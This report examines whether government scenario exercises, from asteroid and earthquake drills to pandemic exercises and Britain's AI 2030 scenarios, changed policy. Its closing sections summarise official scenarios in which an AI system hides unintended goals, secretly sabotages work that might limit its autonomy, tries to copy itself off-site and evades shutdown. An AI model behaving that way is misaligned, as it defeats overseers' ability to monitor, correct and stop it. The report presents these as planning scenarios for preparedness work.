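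The bill that a U.S. Senate committee approved would have created an interagency committee to assess the risks, judge whether the government could keep operating through each one, and write the strategy (*Senate Report 117-254*). The final law gave the main duties to the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, which already handled hurricanes, floods and terrorism.

The department paid for the assessment through a research centre that RAND runs for it. RAND (2024) examined six dangers: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and supervolcanoes. It concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. AI could make other catastrophes more likely, weaken institutions and infrastructure, and perhaps leave humans without effective control of their future. RAND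 recommended more research to reduce the uncertainties, and planning methods that can cope with those that remain.

The assessment came out at the end of October 2024, about ten months late. RAND states that the results do not necessarily reflect the department's views or policy, although Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, treated the assessment as the department's own publication. There is no public sign that the department has completed the annex or FEMA has held the exercise. A restricted version of the annex could exist. If it does not, FEMA has not missed its deadline, because the year it has to hold the exercise has not started. The Act has produced a study that names AI as a catastrophic risk, but no public plan for it.

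### Asteroid exercises and planetary defence

The US agencies NASA and FEMA held five tabletop exercises on asteroid impacts between 2013 and 2024, with help from outside laboratories. The scenarios varied the warning time, which determines which responses are possible. In October 2016, participants had four years, too little for a mission to deflect the asteroid. Its chance of hitting Earth rose from 2% to 65% and then to 100%, with southern California in the impact zone, and participants had to consider a mass evacuation. In 2022, they had about six months. In 2024, they had fourteen years and a 72% chance of impact, so they had to decide whether to pay for a space mission that might prove unnecessary.

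Official plans appeared during the same period. NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The White House published a national strategy at the end of that year and an action plan in June 2018, which assigned tasks to named agencies and set time frames. One of the plan's five goals was to strengthen emergency procedures for an impact and exercise them routinely. A revised plan followed in 2023. NASA tested deflecting an asteroid in September 2022, when its DART spacecraft struck a small one and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour.

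The link between the exercises and the plans is fairly direct. NASA and FEMA took part in both, and the 2018 plan made further exercises official policy. But the exercises probably did more to shape procedures than to win support for planetary defence, because that support had several other causes. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres across. In February 2013, two months before the first exercise, an asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured about 1,500 people. The following year, NASA's inspector general criticised the agency's asteroid programme and reported that its annual budget had grown from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. Much of that growth came before the exercises could have had any effect. The exercises cannot be credited with DART either, because the National Research Council had recommended a deflection test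 in 2010.

The warning arrangements had a real test in January 2025, when the International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, issued a notice about an asteroid called 2024 YR4 after its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 passed 1%. The figure peaked at about 3% in February, and further observations then reduced it almost to zero. The network grew out of work at the United Nations, so the American exercises deserve only part of the credit. In 2024, eleven years after the first exercise, the organisers found that plans for managing an asteroid disaster on the ground were still undefined.

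### ShakeOut and the Los Angeles building rules

*The ShakeOut Scenario* (Jones and colleagues, 2008) describes a magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southern San Andreas Fault. The US Geological Survey, a federal science agency, led the study, and more than 300 experts contributed. They worked out in turn how far the fault would slip, how hard each district would shake, which buildings and pipes would fail, and what the failures would cost. They estimated about 1,800 deaths and $213 billion in losses. California used the scenario for a large emergency exercise in November 2008, and more than five million people joined a public drill, which has become an annual event.

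Seven years later, in October 2015, Los Angeles required owners to strengthen roughly 13,500 old wooden buildings with weak ground floors, typically apartments above open parking, and about 1,500 old, brittle concrete buildings. After receiving an order, owners had seven years to finish the work on a wooden building and 25 years on a concrete one.

The scenario reached the city's rules through Lucy Jones, the seismologist who led the ShakeOut study. She spent 2014 advising Mayor Eric Garcetti under an agreement between the city and the Geological Survey. *Resilience by Design* (2014), the report that resulted, used the ShakeOut earthquake to examine the city's buildings, water supply and telecommunications, and recommended compulsory retrofits for both kinds of building. The council adopted the retrofit requirements the next year. The evidence of an effect on policy is much stronger here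 than for the Pentagon's climate study, because a document or a named official supports each link from the scenario to the law.

Los Angeles might still have acted without ShakeOut. In the 1994 Northridge earthquake, sixteen people died when one apartment building with a weak ground floor collapsed. In 2011 a concrete office building in Christchurch, New Zealand, collapsed and killed 115. In 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* investigated concrete buildings in Los Angeles, and San Francisco passed a compulsory retrofit law for wooden buildings after a separate city study of earthquake losses. Engineers had known about the weaknesses of both kinds of building for decades. The long gap between the scenario and the rules also suggests that the scenario was not enough by itself, though it gave Jones a detailed, local case to present once a new mayor wanted to act.

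### Which of these features does advanced AI have?

In both cases, someone was responsible for the problem for several years. NASA had a permanent office, and Los Angeles had an adviser with a mandate from the mayor and a building department that could enforce the rules. For AI, different bodies are responsible for parts of the problem. In Britain, three bodies share the work on responding to AI agents, and the AI minister's post spans two departments, as the address on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Both institutes test models and could advise in a crisis, but running a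 national response is a different job.

Neither country can measure the hazard as astronomers measure an orbit or geologists measure the slip of a fault. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told MPs in November 2026 that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. That may be reason enough to act, but planners cannot use it to estimate how quickly an incident would spread or how many specialists to hire. Tests of models can provide some of this information, though laboratory results are a less reliable guide to a national emergency than a fault map is to earthquake damage in a city.

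Repeated exercises are easier to arrange, but so far the largest ones on official calendars are mainly about subjects other than AI. The American exercise is about terrorists and cyberattacks. The British one, in 2027, will test home defence against simulated cyber and other security threats, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*. Either could include an AI system acting outside human direction, but neither government has announced that it will.

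Planners in the two older cases also had remedies that engineers understood. A spacecraft can push an asteroid, and a steel frame can hold up a weak ground floor. British officials are still working out how to contain an AI agent. Planetary defence also had few opponents, because nobody profits from an asteroid. Retrofits did cost Los Angeles landlords money, and in 2016 the city let them pass half the cost on to their tenants. Any rule that makes AI companies delay or shut down a system would require a similar agreement over who bears the cost, and the companies have far more at stake than the landlords did.

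## Did pandemic exercises improve preparedness?

Pandemics offer the best available test of whether exercises work, because officials had rehearsed for them for years before a real one occurred. Britain and the United States both ran large exercises in the four years before COVID-19. Officials identified and recorded many of the weaknesses that later led to deaths, but left most of them uncorrected. An earlier American smallpox exercise has a better reputation, but only partly deserves it.

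### Dark Winter

The Dark Winter exercise took place at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, on 22–23 June 2001. According to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the idea came from John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Staff from a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University and from ANSER, a nonprofit research firm, designed and ran it. The Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism in Oklahoma City paid for the exercise. The institute relied on federal grants, so public money may have covered the cost indirectly.

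The players were twelve current and former officials. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. In the scenario, terrorists released smallpox in shopping malls in three cities and infected 3,000 people. *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (CIDRAP News, 2002) reports that the players started with 12 million doses of vaccine and decided to vaccinate patients' contacts and emergency workers first. Six days later there were 2,000 cases in 15 states, and only 1.25 million doses remained. After another week there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, the vaccine had run out, and no more would arrive for at least four weeks.

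Health advisers told the players that they expected to contain the outbreak, but that the worst case was 3 million cases and 1 million deaths. That total follows from the designers' assumption that each patient infects ten others:

3,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 3 million.

In December 2001, Gani and Leach used historical outbreaks to estimate in *Nature* that each case would infect between 3.5 and 6 people. At five infections per case, the same three rounds of infection would produce 375,000 cases, which is still a disaster but far fewer than in the worst case the players heard.

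Most of the findings do not depend on that number. The players knew little about biological attacks, hospitals had no spare capacity, and federal and state leaders quarrelled over vaccine and quarantine. Keating said he and his fellow governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies". Nunn concluded that no federal force could make 300 million people do what they did not want to do.

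### Did Dark Winter create the smallpox stockpile?

The United States already had a stockpile of smallpox vaccine before the Dark Winter exercise in June 2001, although people who favour such exercises sometimes credit Dark Winter with creating it. The government held 15.4 million doses at the time, and the CDC had signed a contract for 40 million more in September 2000, which the Center for Health Security mentions in its own account. The large expansion came after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that autumn. In October the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, sought enough vaccine for every American. By March 2002 one company had a contract to make 209 million doses, CIDRAP News reported.

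Still, the attacks do not fully explain the purchase. The hijackers used no pathogen, and anthrax does not spread from person to person. Officials also had to be persuaded that smallpox might come next, and Dark Winter had presented that threat in a form politicians could easily follow. Nunn described the exercise at a House hearing in July 2001. Randall Larsen, one of its designers, has recalled briefing Vice-President Dick Cheney on 20 September. Jerome Hauer, who played the head of FEMA in the exercise, ran emergency preparedness at the health department in 2002.

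So the exercise reached its audience, and its designers were ready when a focusing event opened Kingdon's policy window. But they were not the only ones warning about smallpox. In the 1990s, Soviet defectors had described work on smallpox weapons, and the order of 2000 shows that the CDC already took the danger seriously. Dark Winter did not start the purchase, but it may have made it larger or faster.

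The claim that Dark Winter led to the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act is weaker. Congress passed the Act in December 2006, more than five years after the exercise. By then Hurricane Katrina had exposed weaknesses in the federal government's disaster response, a deadly strain of bird flu had spread from Asia to Europe, and an earlier programme to buy vaccines and drugs was in trouble. The Act created a senior official for preparedness in the health department and an agency to develop medical countermeasures. Both changes are consistent with Dark Winter's findings, but they could equally have been responses to the later events.

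The stockpile also needed continued funding. When mpox, a disease related to smallpox, spread in the United States in 2022, the government had about 2,400 usable doses of its newer smallpox vaccine. It had let about 20 million doses expire, although it still held a large supply of an older vaccine with more side effects.

### The vaccination campaign of 2002–2003

On 13 December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate people against smallpox before any attack. It was to start with about 500,000 volunteers from hospitals and health departments, who would treat the first patients, followed by up to 10 million other health and emergency workers. Fewer than 40,000 civilians took the vaccine, under 8% of the first target. The armed forces, which could order their members to take it, vaccinated more than 450,000 people by mid-2003.

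The civilian volunteers had reasons to hesitate. Nobody had caught smallpox since 1978, and the vaccine had known risks. In March 2003 doctors began reporting heart inflammation in recently vaccinated people. Congress did not set up compensation for injured volunteers until the end of April, three months after the campaign began. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the CDC on the programme, later criticised the government for not explaining clearly why it wanted these people vaccinated.

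Those who declined the vaccine were not necessarily wrong, since no attack came. But the campaign needed the cooperation that Nunn had said no government could compel. Officials acted on Dark Winter's lesson about vaccine supply, a problem that money could solve, but had much less success with its lesson about trust.

### Exercise Cygnus

Britain's Department of Health commissioned Exercise Cygnus, which its agency Public Health England ran over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health service, the devolved governments, prisons and local emergency groups. The exercise opened in the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) gives the fullest account of what followed, and is the first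 from a public inquiry with access to internal papers.

Public Health England drew 22 lessons from the exercise. Its main conclusion was that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care and mortuaries could not expand fast enough. Organisations had planned separately, and many participants relied on their memories of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. One lesson was that social care would need far more support than it had if hospitals moved patients there to free beds. English hospitals did this in the spring of 2020, discharging about 25,000 people into care homes in a month, according to the National Audit Office.

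In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete across the UK, so at most eight were complete when COVID-19 arrived that January. The finished work included a draft pandemic bill and some planning for excess deaths. The unfinished work included extra capacity in health and social care and a revision of the 2011 national pandemic strategy.

Part of the explanation is that the main conclusion, that the plans were inadequate, did not reach ministers. In February 2017 a committee chaired by the prime minister, Theresa May, discussed pandemic flu, and she noted that it was the greatest risk the country faced. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found no reference to that conclusion at the meeting. Ministers did ask for work on keeping non-essential workers at home, on more varied scenarios, and on "more radical measures" against transmission. Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board,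 whose work plan left out all three.

The board also lacked staff. In August 2017 the senior official for civil emergencies warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough people to the programme. The ministerial committee did not meet after February 2017, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal. Witnesses often blamed those preparations, which the Inquiry accepted had caused delay, but it concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. The Cabinet Office had set aside other work to deal with emergencies at least 32 times since 2009, so a plan that depended on a year without emergencies was unlikely to be finished.

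Secrecy removed another source of pressure, because care home providers and nurses' representatives had not heard about the weaknesses Cygnus found and so could not press for repairs. Only eight of England's local resilience forums, which are local emergency groups, took part. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not obtain the Cygnus report until 2020, through another organisation's legal action.

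### Did Britain prepare for the wrong pandemic?

Before Covid-19, Britain's national risk assessment had a scenario for a flu pandemic and another for a small outbreak of a new infectious disease, but none for a new disease that became a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called this omission "a fundamental error", given the outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, in the 2010s. No British exercise before 2020 had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

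Katharine Hammond, who directed civil emergency planning from 2016 to 2020, gave the strongest defence of the system. She told the Inquiry that nobody can plan for every possible disease and that her office did not have the people to develop many pandemic scenarios. It aimed instead to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. This approach would have been reasonable if the capabilities had existed, but Cygnus had shown that they did not, even for flu.

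The choice of virus probably mattered less than the assumption that nobody would slow its spread. The reasonable worst case was a flu pandemic based on this assumption, so departments planned for many sick and dead people and gave little thought to preventing infections. Cygnus reinforced this by starting in the seventh week of the pandemic, when it was too late to contain the virus. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, called the approach a failure of "doctrine". A severe flu pandemic might have exposed the same gaps.

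British officials had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. The scenario for Exercise Alice, in February 2016, began with three people arriving in hospital with MERS and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. They listed 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health, which had commissioned the exercise, did not assign anyone to carry them out. Officials never finished the quarantine work or the briefing on South Korea. The outbreak in the scenario was far smaller than a pandemic, but the actions would have been useful in one. A more imaginative scenario would not have helped if nobody was responsible for acting on it.

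The Inquiry's report of 19 November 2026 described the consequences. Vesti.bg's *Нов доклад разкрива провал в началото на COVID-19 пандемията* (2026), a Bulgarian summary, reports that British scientists had a working diagnostic test by mid-January 2020, but that for several months the country had no system for mass testing, only arrangements that could handle small numbers of cases. It describes the larger system the government later built as extremely effective.

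### Crimson Contagion

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) designed and managed Crimson Contagion, the main American pandemic exercise before COVID-19. It was a series of events that began in January 2019 and ended with a four-day exercise on 13–16 August. It attracted much less public notice than Event 201, a private pandemic exercise that October which later became a subject of conspiracy theories. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists 19 federal bodies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional groups, and 87 hospitals among the participants.

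In the scenario, tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home. The first American case is in Chicago. The exercise starts 47 days later, with forecasts that 110 million Americans will fall ill, 7.7 million will be hospitalized and 586,000 will die. The stockpiled vaccine does not match the virus, but it could give people some initial protection.

Roughly a quarter of the 33 main findings in the report's summary describe things that went well, such as senior officials meeting virtually instead of in one room. The most serious problems concerned authority and money. The plans put HHS in charge, but it had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to repay them. FEMA has a disaster fund, but a pandemic did not clearly qualify for it. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion at once for vaccines and other supplies, and that the country could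 not make enough masks, needles or drugs. Participants did not understand how to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry in an emergency. States did not know whom to ask for equipment, and HHS and FEMA sent the White House separate briefings.

There is no public tally, like the British one for Cygnus, of how many of these problems the government had corrected before COVID-19. HuffPost, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. White House officials pointed to an executive order on flu vaccines that the president signed in September 2019. The order came only five weeks after the exercise, so it is doubtful that the exercise prompted it. It also did not address who was in charge.

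HHS had very little time to act on the exercise's findings. Robert Kadlec, the senior official who ran the exercise, dated his covering letter 9 December 2019, and the CDC learned of the outbreak in China three weeks later, on 30 December. Changing a disaster law or building mask factories needs Congress and takes much longer than that. But many of the problems were old. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that officials and outside experts had warned of planning deficiencies for decades. HHS itself wrote that the exercise had "confirmed" the main gaps, which implies that they were already known.

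The pandemic then followed the exercise closely. Congress provided its first emergency funding, $8.3 billion, on 6 March 2020, more than six weeks after the first confirmed American case. Later that month the White House moved coordination of the response from HHS to FEMA. Crimson Contagion had identified the right problems, but too late, and no one outside HHS had been required to solve them. HHS restricted its report on the exercise to people with a "need to know" and released it only in September 2020, after a freedom of information request.

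### Hurricane Pam and the federal audits

COVID-19 was not flu, which might excuse the pandemic planners, but FEMA's exercise on a hurricane in New Orleans covered the kind of disaster that later occurred. FEMA paid a contractor to design the exercise, and about 300 federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge for it in July 2004, thirteen months before Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. They worked through the effects of Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm with winds of 120 miles an hour that sent water over the levees, forced a million people to leave and, by the planners' estimate, killed more than 60,000.

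The participants had begun to write detailed plans for rescue, shelter and medical care, but had not finished most of them. Senate investigators found that FEMA had postponed a follow-up workshop because it could not find about $15,000 for travel. The plans for people without cars were particularly lacking in detail. In April 2005 Louisiana made its transport department responsible for organising vehicles to evacuate them, but the department did nothing before the storm. Tens of thousands of people were still in the city when the levees broke.

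Even with the right scenario, officials left funding and responsibilities unsettled. Three failures are easy to confuse here, and each needs a different remedy.

- **The scenario was wrong.** British planners had no scenario for a coronavirus pandemic, and so did not prepare for mass testing. The remedy is a wider range of scenarios.
- **The lesson was right, but nobody paid for it.** Britain's social care and the American supply of masks belong here, along with the Pam workshop. More scenarios would only have produced the same lesson again.
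- **A plan existed, but officials did not use it.** The British government largely abandoned its 2011 pandemic strategy once COVID-19 arrived. In Washington, the National Security Council had written a pandemic playbook in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and *Politico* reported in March 2020 that the Trump administration had not followed it. Officials there called it outdated.

Officials' failure to follow a plan is the hardest of these problems to judge, because ignoring a bad plan can be sensible. The 2011 strategy was written for influenza and contained little about stopping a virus. An exercise can at least show that officials would not follow a plan, while there is still time to replace it.

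Federal audits suggest that agencies often fail to follow up. In May 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that FEMA had completed reviews for only 29% of the disasters the president had declared since January 2017. FEMA also had no formal way to track whether anybody carried out the resulting improvements, even though it is legally required to track remedial actions from national exercises. In 2021 the office examined exercises and real incidents involving biological threats over about a decade. It found recurring problems and no process for monitoring corrective actions that required several agencies to work together.

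The reports may also be less candid than they should be. The National Academies note that the United States has no standard way of conducting these reviews and that worries about legal liability discourage frankness. If an agency counts only the actions it agreed to take, a high completion rate may just mean it agreed to easy ones.

### Exercise Pegasus

The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report within three months and an action plan within six. The government's first exercise on this scale since COVID-19 was Pegasus, in autumn 2025. According to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025), the health department led it, the UK Health Security Agency helped deliver it, and every department was to take part. A smaller tabletop exercise, Solaris, came first. Seventeen local resilience forums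 complained afterwards of problems including inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, as The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported, and the organisers planned to use this feedback to design Pegasus.

Pegasus corrected several faults of Cygnus. It started when the disease emerged and continued through containment and mitigation, on three days between 18 September and 30 October. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025) describes the virus as a new enterovirus from a fictional island. It belonged to a family that usually causes mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis. Participants therefore had to consider how to stop a disease other than flu. The exercise still covered only one disease, though ministers argued in UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) that the lessons would apply to others.

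Publication has been slower than the Inquiry wanted. In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026), a government whip said that a final phase on recovery would take place that summer and the full report would follow in the winter. This schedule leaves more than a year between the containment phase and a public account of how well officials contained the disease, though ministers can argue that an exercise is not over until its last phase.

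The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which finally replaced the 2011 document, already draws on early results from Pegasus, as well as on COVID-19 and the Inquiry. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* puts the investment in health protection behind it at about £1 billion. That is more than Cygnus ever obtained, but a pandemic that killed over 200,000 people in Britain is a much more likely reason for the money than an exercise. The government also now has a public dashboard for its progress on the Inquiry's recommendations, introduced in the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), whereas the lessons of Cygnus had no such public record.

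### Would preparedness have been worse without the exercises?

Defenders of exercises can argue that the poor result in 2020 might have been worse without them, and some evidence supports this. The draft bill that followed Cygnus gave officials a starting point for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. In Louisiana, more than a million people left before Katrina, a larger share than the Pam planners had assumed. But the state had redesigned its evacuation routes after traffic jams during Hurricane Ivan, a real storm in September 2004, so only part of the credit can go to Pam.

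South Korea provides the strongest evidence that exercises help. On 17 December 2019, government disease specialists held a tabletop exercise about a family who fall ill with an unknown pneumonia after visiting China. According to a Reuters report from March 2020, they used it to work out how to test for a new coronavirus, and applied the method when COVID-19 arrived a few weeks later. By then South Korea had spent four years adding isolation beds and laboratories after its MERS outbreak, so the exercise helped specialists use an existing system sooner. British participants in Exercise Alice had discussed much the same problem but had no comparable system.

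Real outbreaks have also led to funding for exercises. After Ebola reached the United States in 2014, Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency money. Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded* reports that some of it went to the office that later ran Crimson Contagion. This makes it harder to tell which lessons officials learned from the exercise and which they had already learned from Ebola.

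Other contingency work may have helped more than the pandemic exercises did. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that preparing for a no-deal exit from the European Union had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19. He cited the roughly 15,000 extra staff the government had recruited and could reassign, its larger stocks of medicines and its better knowledge of supply chains. Dowden had an obvious interest in defending a programme that had displaced pandemic planning, but Cygnus had not produced extra staff or supplies.

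Exercises could also have weakened preparedness by reassuring people. When Hancock became health secretary, officials told him about Cygnus and the board that was following it up. He told the Inquiry that he "found that reassuring". It is unclear whether a minister who had not heard of any exercise would have asked more questions.

Comparing the four nations of the UK does not show whether the exercises improved preparedness. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 Cygnus recommendations when COVID-19 struck, and it had a lower rate of excess deaths in the first wave than England. Wales had an even lower rate, although it had not finished its own programme. The timing of the first outbreaks, the age of the population and the density of the cities all affected these rates. Research on smaller emergencies is also inconclusive. In a 2017 review of studies of health exercises, Skryabina and colleagues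 found that participants usually felt better informed and more confident afterwards, but found little evidence on whether they performed better in a real emergency.

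## What have governments' written scenarios of advanced AI said and changed?

The British government has published two sets of scenarios about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human experts at many cognitive tasks. In the United States, the State Department paid a company for a report on the dangers, and Congress ordered the Pentagon to form a committee on the subject. Between 2023 and 2026, the British scenarios became much more explicit about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. It is far less clear whether any of this work changed what a government did. The best documented use is by Britain's health department, but the published account includes no resulting policy.

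### The first British set

The Government Office for Science wrote its first scenarios in a hurry, to have them ready for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which came out that October, considered a range of scenarios up to 2030. The full set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024, but the office published it only in April 2025. In it, the office warned that its haste might have led it to miss some evidence and perspectives, and that parts of the text might soon be out of date.

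More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed. The office combined workshops with morphological analysis, a method for working out which outcomes of several related variables can occur together. The five uncertainties were how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

The team cut the 32 possible combinations to 13 by testing each extreme against all the others. If it had decided, for example, that very unsafe AI could not coexist with very heavy use of AI, that judgement alone would have removed eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways.

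Having experts vote for the most varied of the 13 was a sensible way to choose five test cases, but it didn't guarantee a balanced set. The office also deliberately left out any future that was largely benign. None of the five scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, so officials could not use them to test a policy in a world where countries worked together well. Yet stronger international collaboration was one of three "low regret" steps the office drew from the scenarios, along with reducing bias in AI models and improving people's AI skills. Almost any government would have favoured these steps anyway, so it is very hard to attribute them to the scenarios.

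Two of the 2023 scenarios involve extremely capable AI. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", anyone can obtain powerful open-source models, and misuse and accidents cause serious harm. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", one system may have become so general that nobody can evaluate it for every use, though AI safety still scores 4 out of 5. Both scenarios touch on misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, but the summaries focus more on misuse, accidents and the difficulty of testing.

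### The 2026 update

By 2026 the first set of scenarios was out of date. AI companies had moved from chatbots to agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In January 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek had released a system that it trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent, and American policy had shifted from safety towards growth. The Government Office for Science rewrote all five scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the science and technology department. Sixteen outside experts reviewed the work or gave advice, including one from Google DeepMind and one from IBM.

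The office kept the original five uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth, labour displacement, because AI could spread widely without replacing many workers. Two extremes for each uncertainty would give 64 combinations, but the office seems to have started mainly from the existing scenarios, and it matched four of its new scenarios to earlier ones.

| 2026 scenario | AI systems by 2030 | Main consequences | Closest 2023 scenario |
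|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | AI spreads about as slowly as electricity once did, and defences contain most harms | AI Disappoints |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Businesses gain from cheap models that anyone can download and alter, but attackers outpace defenders | AI "Wild West" |
| Augmented Growth | As good as an average person at most cognitive tasks | The economy booms, people keep oversight of most work, and allies agree on safety standards after dangerous incidents | None |
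| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Two American companies dominate, British unemployment reaches recession levels, and profits flow abroad | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race gives a misaligned system control of critical systems | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI |

AI progress does not stop in any of the five scenarios. Even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The office renamed its "AI Disappoints" scenario partly because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively.

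Augmented Growth filled the gap in the first set, with a score of 5 for both security and global cooperation, but the safety score of the most advanced scenario fell from 4 to 1. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems in Open Frontier too, although it has the lowest capability score. Those systems then run vast numbers of copies of themselves, accumulate resources and evade attempts to shut them down. Open Frontier is therefore a good reason for planners not to wait until AI outperforms experts at everything, as they might if they read only Take-Off.

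### Take-Off

Take-Off is the closest thing to an official public account of how Britain might face a loss of control over AI. In its scenario, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. They also do the research that improves AI, so each advance speeds up the next, and decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs arrive within a few years.

The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which controls access to the best systems. The government uses them first. Its closest intelligence allies, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind. The race is as tense as the Cold War, because even a small lead could let one country use cyberwarfare to leave another "blind and defenceless". Under this pressure,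 companies and governments neglect safety and rush AI into critical systems.

During its training, the leading system has acquired goals of resisting human control and gaining influence. Its makers did not intend these goals and do not know about them. The system secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated or doubtful, and each repair appears to work. Nobody can verify its internal reasoning. People still sign off on important decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations that they struggle to understand. (Some of these details, such as the leaked memo and the nationalised Chinese industry, also occur in *AI 2027*, a private scenario from April 2025.)

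Meanwhile the British economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, but unemployment rises above recession levels. Only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs. Most of the gains go to people who own assets, and there are mass protests.

The main narrative ends in 2030, before the system does anything catastrophic. A short outlook to 2040 lists what might follow: cyberattacks, disrupted national infrastructure, manipulation of powerful people and, in the most extreme case, a threat to human existence.

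This ending makes Take-Off less useful for emergency planning. Unlike Britain's planning assumption for river floods, it gives no figures for how many services would fail or how long they would take to restore, so officials cannot use it to decide how many engineers or generators they need.

It raises the different and harder question of what evidence would persuade officials to act. If a system hides its goals this well, the early signs would look much like ordinary software faults. The office advises departments to work out what to monitor to know which future they are approaching. That is good advice, but in Take-Off the most obvious indicators, such as the number of unresolved incidents, would be misleading.

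### Leaving out the likelihoods

The Government Office for Science placed estimates of each scenario's likelihood outside the scope of its 2026 report. This is partly justified, because the report's two figures for the pace of AI progress would lead to very different odds for the Take-Off scenario. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete about half the time. The office reported that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means it doubled roughly every three months. But the report's evidence annex gives a doubling time of about seven months, at which 4 minutes would have grown only to about 40 minutes. The slower figure comes from earlier research covering a longer period, so both could be correct.

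Giving scenarios probabilities could also do harm. A department told that Take-Off had a 5% chance might ignore it, while a newspaper might report that the government was forecasting rogue AI. The *Observer* reported the Pentagon's climate study as a forecast even though the study gave no probability.

Someone still has to judge which scenarios are likely. When the health department used them, it treated highly capable AI as a certainty and dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier. This may have been reasonable, but another department could have planned for Slow Burn alone. The office also hinted at probabilities. One of its key findings was that a few large companies would probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI, whereas in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at that level. Readers can infer that the office thinks Open Frontier is less likely than some of the other scenarios,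 but not by how much.

Publishing the range of the experts' estimates beside the scenarios might be better. If half the experts gave Take-Off a 1% chance and half gave it 30%, departments would learn that experts disagree deeply, which is more useful than an average or no figure.

### Leaving out the British government

Both sets also assume that the British government introduces no new policies in response to AI, so that departments can use the scenarios to test their own. If a scenario already included a new regulator, officials could not use it to find out what difference the regulator would make.

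This assumption makes the futures bleaker. In the first set, the Government Office for Science acknowledged that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. A reader who forgets the assumption could take the scenarios as predictions rather than tests, or conclude that Britain is helpless. The governments of the United States and China, by contrast, can still take control of companies and restrict exports in them.

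The rule is also hard to follow consistently. Augmented Growth, the most favourable of the five futures, depends partly on the kind of government action that the method is supposed to exclude. In this scenario, countries including the Five Eyes nations have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain belongs to that intelligence alliance, so it has presumably helped to write the standards. AI has also transformed public services, which could hardly happen without decisions by ministers.

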